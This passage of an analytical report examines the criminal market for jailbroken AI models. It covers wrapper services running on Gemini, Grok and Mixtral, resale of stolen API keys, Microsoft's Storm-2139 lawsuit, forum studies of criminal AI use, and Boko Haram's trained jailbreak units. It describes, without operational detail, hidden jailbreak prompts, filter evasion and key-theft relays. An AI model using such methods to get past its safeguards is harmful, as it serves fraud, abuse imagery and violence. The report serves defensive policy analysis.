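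Lin and colleagues also found two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the addresses received $28,325 in 84 payments, or about $16,000 a month. These payments are better evidence than a price list because they are on public record. But 57 of them added up to only $1,542, or $27 each, which is less than any known price of a WormGPT subscription. There were also far fewer payments than the 200 paying customers the programmer claimed in early August, though he may have had other ways to take money. Payments continued for more than a month after WormGPT had supposedly closed, and some may have come from people who, like the researchers, paid and got nothing.

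### Grok, Mixtral and Gemini under other names

By 2025, sellers were using the WormGPT name for wrappers around much better models. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, used Telegram to get access to two that sellers had advertised on BreachForums, another criminal forum, in October 2024 and February 2025. He concluded that the first ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, and the second on xAI's Grok.

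His evidence is mostly the chatbots' own answers to questions about themselves. A chatbot can misidentify its underlying model, and a seller can instruct it to give a false answer. The Mixtral case is somewhat stronger because the chatbot's answers also included technical details that fit Mixtral's design.

In The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Simonovich says that xAI could in theory recognise the seller's instructions and cut off access, though he expects xAI and sellers to keep adapting to each other. Mistral AI can't cut off access if a seller runs Mixtral on a private computer.

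The Grok-based service also suggests that a seller can easily change what runs behind the interface. Simonovich obtained the hidden instructions that the seller attached to customers' requests, and a few days later he obtained a different set. The seller seems to have wanted to stop people from reading them, so this was probably not a response to a patch. But a seller could replace a jailbreak in the same way, without customers having to do anything.

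The prices of these services are less clear than the news coverage suggests. Simonovich's account of the original WormGPT gives prices of €60 to €100 a month, €550 a year, and about €5,000 for a private installation. The Record applies the same figures to the later versions. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* also applies the yearly and private prices to the newer tools and attributes them to Simonovich. Prices may have stayed the same for two years, or the old ones may have been repeated because the newer tools share the name. The Mixtral version's Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, but some may have been researchers or other curious people, so the figure doesn't show how many people paid.

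Xanthorox is the best-confirmed case of a seller hiding that its product ran on a commercial model. Its developer announced it in October 2024 and said that it ran custom-built models on its own servers and did not depend on companies such as OpenAI or Google. A subscription cost $300 a month, and a package with extra features cost $2,500 a year. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, tested it for Trend Micro and noticed that much of its set-up served to jailbreak the model, which would be strange if the developer had built the model. When they asked, the chatbot repeatedly identified itself as Google's Gemini.

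The researchers told Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models. This confirmation is stronger evidence than anything a chatbot reveals about itself, because Google can check its own records. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that the service used several commercial AI products, including Gemini, and that Google disabled all the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox.

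Xanthorox wrote clear, effective malicious code when Sancho and colleagues asked for it. But it could not search the internet, it had no information about fairly recent software flaws, and under its terms, users could be banned for making phishing sites. The researchers suggest that the developer limited the service because Google might otherwise have noticed what customers were doing. If they are right, monitoring lowers the value of a jailbreak that still works, because the seller has to offer customers less to keep the account. The original WormGPT also restricted its customers, but no supplier could cut it off, and its maker was probably more worried about publicity.

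Xanthorox may have survived Google's action. Rapid7's overview from June 2026, four months after Google's report, includes a screenshot of Xanthorox's prices, though the screenshot could be older. Rapid7 describes a volatile market with many short-lived or fraudulent services, and calls the smaller brands "scam-of-the-month" services. It warns that prices are "indicative, not definitive", since takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them.

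Ciancaglini and Sancho describe a calmer market, in which new brands no longer appear every week and a handful of sellers have lasted. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if a few sellers persist while other brands come and go. Frequent patching of jailbreaks should also consolidate the market in this way, but so would buyers learning to avoid frauds. In both accounts, sellers rarely build their own models. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no home-grown model running on criminals' own machines, which is unsurprising because training a competitive model costs far more than jailbreaking an existing one.

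### Kriminal

A newer service, Kriminal, operates on the ordinary web and can be found through Google. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* (2026) lists five price tiers for it.

| Tier | Price per month | Messages included | Price per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | – |
| Agent | $12.99 | About 200 | 6.5 cents |
| Operative | $34.99 | About 600 | 5.8 cents |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | About 1,200 | 5.0 cents |
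| Ghost | $99 | About 1,800 | 5.5 cents |

Customers can also pay per message, at ten cents for the standard model. The cheapest paid tier costs less than a twentieth of what Xanthorox charged.

Kriminal's operators deny on a cybercrime network that it is a jailbreak around someone else's model. ThreatDown, a security company, read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser and found a list of suppliers, with links to the pages where the operators top up their credit. The list names Grok as the main engine for all chats, and the chatbot also identified itself as Grok when ThreatDown asked. The list is stronger evidence than Simonovich had for the Grok-based service he examined, because the operators wrote it for their own use. The code lists versions of Grok 3, while the chatbot called itself Grok 4, so ThreatDown may be overstating Kriminal's capability when it says the service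 sells "frontier AI".

According to the code, Kriminal also offers Anthropic's Claude for long documents. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* rightly treats that link as less certain, because the code does not show how the operators got access and the chatbot did not confirm it. SiliconANGLE notes that the service breaches Grok's terms of use, and that it was not publicly known whether anyone had acted against the accounts behind it.

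ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only part of the business. The payment company sees a payment but not what it bought, and the company that carries the site's traffic can't tell what the traffic is for. Closing the whole operation could take a dozen separate complaints. That seems right for a complete shutdown, but xAI could do more alone than this suggests. It supplies Kriminal's main model and receives the requests themselves, with the jailbreak attached. If xAI closed the accounts, the operators would have to open new ones or move their customers to another model. They already route some requests to Mistral and Llama models, so they might switch quickly, though perhaps with worse answers.

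Kriminal's operators claim on its home page that it has more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages. If those figures are true, the average user has sent about eight messages. At ten cents each, the messages would have brought in about $1,840. But if every user had bought the cheapest paid subscription, the operators would be taking in almost $30,000 a month. The published prices and user numbers are consistent with either amount, and the operators have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

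### Why the market may look larger than it is

Most of the evidence on these shops since 2024 comes from security companies, which gain when the market looks large. Simonovich's report recommends Cato's products, Sancho and colleagues mention a Trend Micro filter that detects such misuse, and ThreatDown's page advertises a longer report and warns that readers have six months to prepare. These companies have more reason to publicise a new brand than to find out whether anyone bought it, so their remarks playing down the market deserve extra weight. Sancho and colleagues found Xanthorox underwhelming, and Rapid7 warns that some services are little more than public models at inflated prices. The companies' commercial interest doesn't make their technical findings wrong, and Google confirmed the most important one.

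Buyers have also complained. ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* quotes a review that called WormGPT "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT", and some buyers accused its developer of running a scam. According to Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, fraud among sellers is one reason many criminals misuse legitimate models directly.

The shops also compete with free products. Ciancaglini and Sancho report that KawaiiGPT, a wrapper around several commercial models that anyone can download, does much the same job as the paid services. ThreatDown counted 6,644 open-weight models whose publishers label them as uncensored or something similar, according to SiliconANGLE. Those models had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days, though the same person or program can download a model many times, and plenty of users want them for fiction or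 erotica. Ciancaglini and Sancho know of no uncensored model that they consider as powerful as the jailbroken Gemini behind Xanthorox. A shop can probably charge for that extra power and for convenience, but not for much else. Forum posts are better evidence than price lists of whether many criminals want to pay.

### The comparison with exploit kits

Long before chatbots, criminals were renting out exploit kits, which are regularly updated packages of attacks on web browsers and their add-ons. When someone visits a page that hosts a kit, the kit checks which software the visitor has and tries an attack that fits. If the attack works, the kit installs whatever malware the customer has chosen.

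In *Manufacturing Compromise* (2012), Grier, Ballard and colleagues studied the trade in these kits. The leading one, Blackhole, accounted for 29% of the 77,000 malicious web addresses in their data. Customers could rent a ready-made Blackhole server for between $50 an hour and $500 a month. For that price, Blackhole's author handled the hosting, registered the web addresses and occasionally supplied new attacks. A licence cost $700 for three months or $1,500 for a year, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

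A jailbreak shop works much like an exploit kit business. The customer pays a subscription and needs little skill, and the seller responds to whatever defenders do. Exploit kits also show that such a business can survive constant disruption. The web addresses that Grier and colleagues tracked lasted a median of 2.5 hours, yet the kits kept infecting thousands of people. Counting patched jailbreaks could mislead defenders about how much they have disrupted a shop, as counting blocked addresses would have in 2012.

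Disruption may still help if it makes the service more expensive. Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* reports that when Angler, a leading exploit kit, declined in 2016, its rival Neutrino doubled its rent from $3,500 to $7,000 a month. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) followed a Russian criminal market from 2010 to 2017 and found that criminals used expensive attacks less widely. If jailbreak shops work the same way, patches could reduce misuse by raising prices, even if sellers always find a replacement. Kriminal's $12.99 tier suggests that patches have not raised prices so far, though the price might also be low because few people will pay more.

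Jailbreak wrappers differ from exploit kits in some ways that favour defenders. An attack on a browser keeps working on every computer whose owner has not installed the fix, so kit authors can rely on old attacks for a long time. Allodi found that they added new ones much more slowly than people often assumed. When an AI company patches a model on its own servers, the fix applies everywhere at once, and the seller needs a new jailbreak immediately. Browser makers also had no way to switch Blackhole off, whereas a wrapper sends every request to the company whose rules it breaks, and someone has to pay that company for each answer.

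Trust between buyers and sellers also differs. In Allodi's market, administrators punished cheats, and most sellers used an escrow service, which holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Sellers usually gave the public reference number of the flaw their product exploited, so buyers could look it up before paying. Subscribers to a jailbreak shop often can't tell which model is behind it or how long the jailbreak will last, and three of the sellers that Lin and colleagues paid simply kept the money. The contrast is partly due to selection, because Allodi deliberately chose a well-run market when many others were full of cheats. If jailbreak sellers adopted escrow and built reputations, they would remove one of the main obstacles to the market's growth.

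Sellers find it harder to stop depending on an AI company's servers. They can move to open-weight models and accept weaker answers, or keep replacing the accounts that companies close. Google reports a thriving black market in access keys stolen from paying customers, who are then billed for other people's use.

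## Stolen AI accounts and Microsoft's lawsuit against their resellers

Using a jailbreak on a commercial model requires an account. Someone has to pay for that account, and the AI company may close it after noticing the misuse. Sellers can avoid both problems by using somebody else's account.

To use someone else's AI account, a thief often needs only its access key, a long string of characters that the customer's software sends with each request so that the AI company knows whom to bill. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the fullest public record of the lawsuit described below, developers sometimes leave keys in code that they publish, and criminals have built programs that search for them.

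The victim then pays for the thief's usage. Rapid7 adds that a stolen key can let criminals avoid restrictions tied to their own identity, and may give them access to more capable models than they could otherwise use.

Banning an account over a stolen key also hurts the customer who owns the account. When staff at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, confirm misuse, they normally email the customer and offer a chance to explain or fix the problem. They may suspend the account if the misuse is severe or continues. If the key was stolen, the email goes to a company that has done nothing wrong. Waiting for a response probably gives the thief some extra time, but the email also alerts the owner, who can cancel the key. The seller then moves on to another stolen key.

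Microsoft lets certain approved customers loosen its content filters or turn off its abuse monitoring. A thief with one of their keys would face weaker safeguards from the start, so it would make sense to require stricter login checks for these customers.

### Keys for sale in 2026

*AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, describes one forum user who offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and another who advertised access to several models as a way to save money. Both sellers were new to the forums but quickly attracted interest and endorsements from other users. Sophos warns that it has not validated many of the claims it found. The "brokered" keys may not all be stolen, since a reseller could open accounts under a false name. Rapid7 is more definite: it shows forum listings for stolen AI accounts and considers free tools and stolen access the usual choice at the cheap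 end of the market. Neither company estimates how many accounts are traded.

Sophos also noticed that many people on these forums did not know how to use what was on sale. They asked each other for help with everything from basic set-up to getting round safeguards, and from January 2026 more of them tried to hire specialists, including prompt writers. Access and technique are therefore separate goods, though wrapper services sell them together.

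### Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 describes such a business in detail. The account below is mostly Microsoft's, and the defendants may dispute it.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images with DALL-E, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft offers through Azure. The keys belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft admits in the complaint that it doesn't know exactly how the group got all the keys. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) attributes the thefts to credentials that customers had exposed publicly.

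The group provided customers with a program that had a simple form for requesting images, so they did not have to write code. Its relay server passed their requests to Microsoft with a stolen key and sent back the results. The software also helped the group work out how to get past Microsoft's filters. Microsoft alleges that the group sold this access along with detailed instructions, often at several levels of service and price, and that customers made thousands of harmful images. Many were sexual images of celebrities, made without their consent.

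Microsoft divides the members into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. It named the first four people in this table, listed by their online names, as defendants.

| Online name | Apparent location | Alleged role |
|---|---|---|
| Fiz | Iran | Controlled the web page and code that distributed the customers' program; had stolen keys |
| Drago | United Kingdom | Had a relay for Azure and several other companies' AI services; had stolen keys |
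| Asakuri | Vietnam | Had a similar relay; had stolen keys |
| cg-dot | Hong Kong | Maintained a version of the relay for Google's cloud, with what appear to be stolen Google keys |
| Not published | Illinois | Had access to the relay software |
| Sekrit | Austria | Linked to a website that the service relied on |

Microsoft dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois, at least for now, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case.

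The complaint also covers seven unnamed users. Four made abusive images of celebrities. The other three, who seem to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, used the stolen access but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules. They may have wanted an image generator that someone else paid for. If many customers were like them, some of this trade would continue even if no jailbreaks worked.

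The size of the business is unclear, because Microsoft's statements and complaint include no prices or revenue. Someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers that a single relay had over 3,500 users, but may have been trying to get a rival into trouble. The complaint claims a loss of "at least $5,000", but that is a legal minimum rather than an estimate. As one option for damages, Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which comes to $500,000 to $6.25 million.

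### The lawsuit and the group's reaction

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The judge allowed it to seize a website the service depended on, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft says the first filing helped it learn more about the group. It named four defendants on 27 February, ten weeks after it sued.

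The amended complaint contains seven claims. One is for unauthorised access to computers, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Two use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted software or supplying tools to do so. Microsoft also makes a trademark claim, because the images carried a hidden label with its name, and a racketeering claim based on fraud with stolen credentials. The last two, under Virginia law, are for trespass on its computers and interference with its customers' contracts.

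Most of these claims depend on the stolen keys, so even a complete victory for Microsoft would settle little about people who jailbreak a model from an account they pay for.

After the seizure, members of the group speculated about which of them Microsoft had sued, and someone posted Fiz's real name. Others published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members then emailed the lawyers, blaming one another. Microsoft presents this as evidence of effective disruption and a powerful deterrent. The reaction shows that members were worried, and a group whose members inform on each other will find it harder to work together. But it doesn't show that they stopped selling access, or that their customers failed to find another supplier.

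Microsoft's chronology suggests that cancelling the stolen keys did more to stop the misuse than the lawsuit did. According to the complaint, the group used the keys from at least July to September 2024 and would have continued if Microsoft had not invalidated and replaced them. Microsoft sued about three months later. Cancelling keys did not stop the misuse quickly, though, as it continued until at least 17 September, more than seven weeks after Microsoft discovered it. Either some keys stayed active for a long time or the group kept finding new ones. Microsoft also expected the group to resume if it obtained more keys.

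The outcome of the lawsuit is still uncertain. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases through June 2026, describes the seizure but mentions no judgment or arrests. It also reports arrests in Nigeria over one phishing service and prison sentences in Egypt over another, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned similar results in this case. In early 2025, Microsoft was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere, and criminal investigations can take years.

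### Whether closing a service lasts

In *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, the security writer Schneier called the suit a positive move but was not sure it would matter in the end. Microsoft's statements include no measurements of misuse before and after the seizure, which could settle the question. The best substitute is a study of a similar trade, DDoS-for-hire, in which websites called booters charge a fee to flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need little technical skill.

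*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of the largest police operation against booters up to that time. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 hit 11 booters, nine of which had come back after the first. British police also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered.

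The researchers recorded visits to the seized addresses and used traffic estimates for the replacement sites. They counted attacks using data from two networks of decoy machines, the security company Netscout, and the booters' own websites. They compared the weekly totals with those expected from earlier trends and the time of year. Some of the researchers had helped the police to monitor and rank booters beforehand, which might have inclined them to find that the seizures had worked, but their results are mostly discouraging.

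| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | No clear effect |

Even the six-week fall may be partly seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on the takedown's effect.

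The operation hurt individual sellers much more than the trade as a whole. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never came back, and the replacement sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. Yet the number of attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over some of the business and that customers may also have changed methods. About a quarter of the visitors to seized sites visited more than one of them, so many customers already knew of alternatives.

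The operation seems to have had a longer effect on people's beliefs. On the hacking forum the researchers followed, users became more afraid of arrest, and the idea that booters were legal became much less common. Cheaper measures have also had some success. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months while they rose elsewhere, but the effect faded soon after the advertisements ended.

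Microsoft's other cases have had mixed results. After it acted against Fox Tempest, a service that made malware look like legitimate software, the operators tried to move their customers to another supplier, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026). Its 2023 action against Storm-1152, which created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts to sell, was more encouraging. Sign-ups fell by about 60%, which Microsoft says closely matched the share of sign-ups that turned out to be abusive. That would mean nearly all the fake sign-ups stopped, at least at first. But in its case list, Microsoft describes the 60% as a fall in fraudulent sign-ups alone, which would be a smaller success.

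### What carries over to jailbreak sellers

A jailbreak seller can also replace a website in a day or two, and seizing the site does not remove the demand. Customers who follow the seller on Telegram or Discord will soon learn the new address. Many would probably leave, as they did with the booters, but some would go to a competitor. A first large round of seizures might noticeably reduce misuse, but later rounds might have less effect because the remaining sellers would be better prepared.

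The main difference from booters, as from exploit kits, is that a jailbreak seller depends on the company it abuses. Booters often send their traffic through badly configured machines across the internet that no single company can switch off. A jailbreak seller who comes back with a new website still needs a working key and a working jailbreak, and the AI company can take away both. So the effects of a seizure should last longer if the company cancels the keys at the same time.

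Some of Storm-2139's relays also worked with other companies' models, so a provider who lost Microsoft's keys could have switched customers to those. Cancelling keys therefore works best when several companies do it together.

Jailbreak misuse is also harder to measure. Vu and colleagues could use decoy machines to count attacks, but outsiders have no way to count harmful answers from a private model. Only the AI companies could do a comparable study, by publishing how much misuse they detect each week before and after a seizure.

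The effect of a temporary closure may also depend on the type of harm. Closing booters for six weeks prevents six weeks of attacks, but closing a jailbreak shop for that long might only delay someone working on a long project.

### Account enforcement as a third line of defence

Account checks, key cancellation and legal action are a third type of defence, alongside patches and broad defences, and can work regardless of which jailbreak the customer uses. A company may be able to spot a stolen key from a sudden rise in spending or from use in an unfamiliar place, without understanding the prompt.

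These measures add a term to the cost model:

cost per user = share of the jailbreak's cost + (accounts used × cost per account)

In the earlier example, 500 people share a universal jailbreak for $20 each. Suppose that a project takes three months and a stolen key costs $30 (also invented numbers). If each key lasts a month, the user needs three, and the total is $110. If the company cancels each key after a week, the user needs 13, and the total is $410. Sharing the jailbreak with more people doesn't reduce the cost of the keys. People can share a key as well, but heavier use makes the key easier to notice.

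This works less well if keys are almost free, as they may be for someone who collects them from public code. Companies then need to reduce the supply. Microsoft's complaint quotes guidance that recommends businesses replace keys with logins tied to a particular identity, or else monitor their keys and change them regularly. But keys were still the default for most Azure services when Microsoft wrote the complaint. Changing that default might prevent more misuse than suing the people who exploit it.

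Identity checks at sign-up do not stop a thief using a key stolen from a customer who has already passed them, and they may make such keys more valuable. Rapid7 also found criminals advertising services that beat these checks with faked faces and documents.

Account enforcement probably works best against shops and their heavier customers, because they generate a lot of activity to detect. Someone who needs only a few answers may get them before anyone notices the key is stolen, and people who run open-weight models themselves don't need an account.

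## Whether cybercriminals use jailbroken models: a study of forum posts

The cost model's example assumed that 500 people would share a universal jailbreak. The shops and the trade in stolen accounts show that sellers expect customers, but they don't show how many customers exist or whether the product helps them commit crimes. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for evidence in posts on cybercrime forums. They conclude that AI has changed cybercrime much less than people feared, and that jailbroken models have done little to help beginners.

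### How the researchers chose what to read

The study uses CrimeBB, an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre with more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Some of the forums are about hacking, while others cover video game cheats, romance scams or ways to make money from search engines. The researchers searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. The search was deliberately loose and included words like "model", so many of these threads probably have little to do with AI.

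Two researchers analysed 3,203 of the threads. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from topics that a clustering program had identified. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from plain-language instructions). About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant. The rest were misleading on their own, because they entirely missed some common uses of AI that appeared in the random samples. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

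The team later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and analysed another 575. The total grew by 79% in seven months, perhaps because members were talking about AI far more, because the archive had become more complete, or both. The extension is weaker evidence than the original study because the language model selected 95% of the new threads analysed (548 of 575), compared with 81% of the original sample, and the researchers had already warned against relying on that method alone.

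### What forum members say about jailbreaks

Until late 2024, sellers advertised "Dark AI", meaning chatbots like WormGPT, on most of the major forums. Members mostly replied by asking for free access or speculating about the future of hacking. Those who described their results often said the chatbots could not produce usable code without a lot of expert help. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had successfully used one to learn hacking or build working tools.

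There was also little discussion, with fewer than 25 threads mentioning WormGPT at any one time. Reddit's jailbreaking forum was very popular before it closed, so much of the demand for jailbreaks probably comes from hobbyists rather than criminals.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Mentions of Malicious AI Tools Spike 200%*, the security company Kela found that discussions of jailbreaks on cybercrime forums rose by 52% in 2024, and mentions of malicious AI tools and tactics by 219%. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found that talk of Dark AI declined after early 2024. Kela's category is broader, and the company may have watched different forums. A count of mentions also includes advertisements, news stories and requests for free copies, so it can triple without anyone getting more use from the tools.

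As interest in Dark AI declined, forum members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models, with some early success. After late 2024 they became frustrated. Working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week, whereas a good public prompt from early 2023 probably lasted at least four months. In the cost model, a shorter life greatly raises the cost per user. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and gains four new users a day. It would cost $20 per user if it lasted 125 days and reached 500 people, but about $357 per user if it lasted a week and reached 28.

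The one-week lifetime of jailbreaks is an impression from forum posts rather than a measurement. Members may blame a patch for a failure when they have copied the prompt wrongly. The posts also describe public jailbreaks, which AI companies can read about too, so a jailbreak that a small group kept to itself might last much longer.

Some members moved to open-weight models, on which old jailbreaks keep working, but found them slow, demanding on hardware and much less capable.

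Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) supports much of this, even though Check Point sells security products. It also reports that copy-and-paste jailbreaks are becoming ineffective. Members of one forum told people looking for a Claude jailbreak that no easy public ones remained, and that developing a new one was expensive because Anthropic eventually closes the accounts involved. Account bans therefore make jailbreaks more expensive to find as well as to use. Members estimated that a capable private model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months to train. One seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive".

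In the 2026 data, Hughes and colleagues found that forum members still cared a lot about jailbreaks and that the methods had become more elaborate. Check Point describes a packaged jailbreak for an AI coding agent (a program that writes and runs code with little supervision). The jailbreak's distributor posted screenshots of malware supposedly produced with it. If such packages work, a beginner could reuse an elaborate method as easily as people once copied a one-paragraph jailbreak from Reddit.

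### How much credit safeguards deserve

Hughes and colleagues are critical of the AI industry in general, but they think its safeguards are working. Even when people can get around a safeguard, doing so takes time and money, which matters most for schemes that earn little per attempt and have to run at a large scale.

The study's best evidence comes from images. In 2023, a forum member was selling fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Customers would have had little reason to pay if mainstream products had made such pictures for free. The researchers suggest tracking these prices over time to measure how well safeguards work, which seems a good idea, since a price is easier to observe than the number of people a safeguard has deterred. In early 2026, Grok's image generator did produce sexualised pictures of real people with few restrictions. So many people used it for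 this that there were calls to ban X, the platform it was built into. This is the closest the paper comes to an experiment on what happens without safeguards, though it concerns images that require no skill to use.

The evidence that safeguards held members back is less convincing for hacking. Many forum members said that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had weaker safeguards than American ones. If safeguards were the main obstacle, beginners should have switched to DeepSeek and reported successes. But the researchers found no credible accounts of members using any model to find new vulnerabilities or meaningfully improve malware. Apparently, either beginners lacked the skill to use what the models gave them, or the models weren't good enough. Safeguards may well have hindered them too, but the posts can't show by how much.

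Market saturation also limits what criminals gain from AI. Some members fill websites with AI-written articles to earn advertising revenue. The income from each page fell as more people did this and as Google began to answer searches with its own AI summaries, so members produced more pages. Selling AI-written e-books, another common scheme, often brings in only a few hundred dollars a week. Romance scammers complained that potential victims had become more suspicious or were turning to chatbots for romance instead.

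Saturation limits profits more reliably than it limits harm. A scammer who sends ten times as many messages to earn the same income bothers more people and may well hurt more of them. Most of these schemes also need no jailbreak, because an article or an advertisement for a scam can look like a legitimate one, so neither patches nor broad defences would do much to stop them.

The extension to July 2026 changed the findings on adoption but not the main conclusion. From January, members began using Claude on a large scale, mostly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and many people who finished an AI-built product failed to make money from it. Some fraudsters were still doing low-paid manual work on the side. In May, Rediff's *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026) quoted Collier saying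 of AI tools that "it's not delivering them real benefits in their own work". That now looks slightly too strong, since the extended paper concludes that already skilled members use AI coding effectively.

### Why jailbroken models make poor hacking teachers

Hughes and colleagues think the common worry that a jailbroken chatbot could teach a complete beginner to hack is overstated, partly because beginners don't need to learn much. Forums are full of ready-made scripts they can buy or download. Most cybercrime businesses depend less on programming than on finding customers, handling payments and avoiding bans, and a chatbot that will write malware does not help much with these.

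Beginners also struggle to use the answers. Several members said you have to know what to ask for and be able to spot mistakes. When one person posted instructions for disguising malware with an AI's help, another joked that a security analyst facing such opponents could finish the day's work in an hour. People skilled enough to check the code often want help with routine programming, which an ordinary chatbot will provide without a jailbreak.

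The researchers' third reason is social. Newcomers come to the forums for company and status as well as information, and many dislike AI-written posts. Hughes and colleagues interpret the long threads about Dark AI as a shared pastime in which people enjoy getting a chatbot to talk about forbidden things, much as beginners install a hacker's operating system without using it.

This third argument has a selection problem. People who post on a forum are the ones who want human company. Someone who learned to hack alone with a chatbot would have no need to join and so would not appear in the data. The forums have been losing traffic for years, so the number of people who learn elsewhere could be growing.

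The argument about ready-made scripts is stronger, but it applies only to cybercrime. A person who wants to make a weapon can't download a working one, so technical instruction might help them more than it helps a beginner on a hacking forum.

### Users whom the forums miss

The study covers forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little insight into private groups, larger criminal organisations or people who communicate only in private. They set out to study the ordinary underground rather than governments. Some of the forums' former users may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. But the researchers argue that if AI were giving criminals a large advantage, someone would be selling it on the forums, as has happened with other useful tools.

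That is reasonable for ready-made scripts, which still work after being widely advertised, but less so for jailbreaks, because their owners have a reason to keep them secret or sell them only through a wrapper. Check Point similarly notes that more capable criminals leave far fewer traces on open forums.

Its main example is VoidLink, a professional-quality set of tools for breaking into Linux systems and staying there. The developer's leaked files showed that one person had built it with a commercial AI coding tool, producing 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Before the leak, Check Point had assumed that a team spent months on it. The case is still consistent with the Cambridge findings, because the developer already knew a lot about security, but a study of forum posts would have missed it.

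AI companies can observe some misuse that doesn't appear in forum posts. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, 560 of which had used Claude to develop malware. They scored each account's risk out of 100, based on the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

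These users are not a representative sample either, because Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to analyse. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. Banned users also may not have needed a jailbreak, since models comply with many requests that look harmless one at a time.

Their results do not necessarily conflict with the forum study, although technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28) and forum members thought that skill decided who benefited. The score partly reflects what users asked Claude to do and what harm might follow, so a beginner who attempts something dangerous can score highly and still fail. The two studies would conflict directly only if unskilled users were succeeding as often as skilled ones, and neither study measured that.

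Some users do succeed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI at every stage. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it, took data from about 200 customers of one software company. Attackers in the same collective used a stolen AI key to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks, so such a key can keep working for weeks. Anthropic says these are its most notable cases rather than typical ones. It also argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but a selection of striking cases is weak evidence for that claim.

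The most worrying evidence concerns Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a security researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. Her *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members of both main factions described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other commercial models for help with weapons, explosives and tactics.

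Members of the faction aligned with Islamic State said foreign operatives had visited their camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, including in how to jailbreak models. One session reportedly drew 30 to 50 people. Both factions set up special units to query the models, manage paid accounts and pass answers to fighters. When a model refused, a trained user could ask the trainers for help, and when an account became unusable, the unit could switch to another. Leaders gave access only to trusted operators to keep control (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

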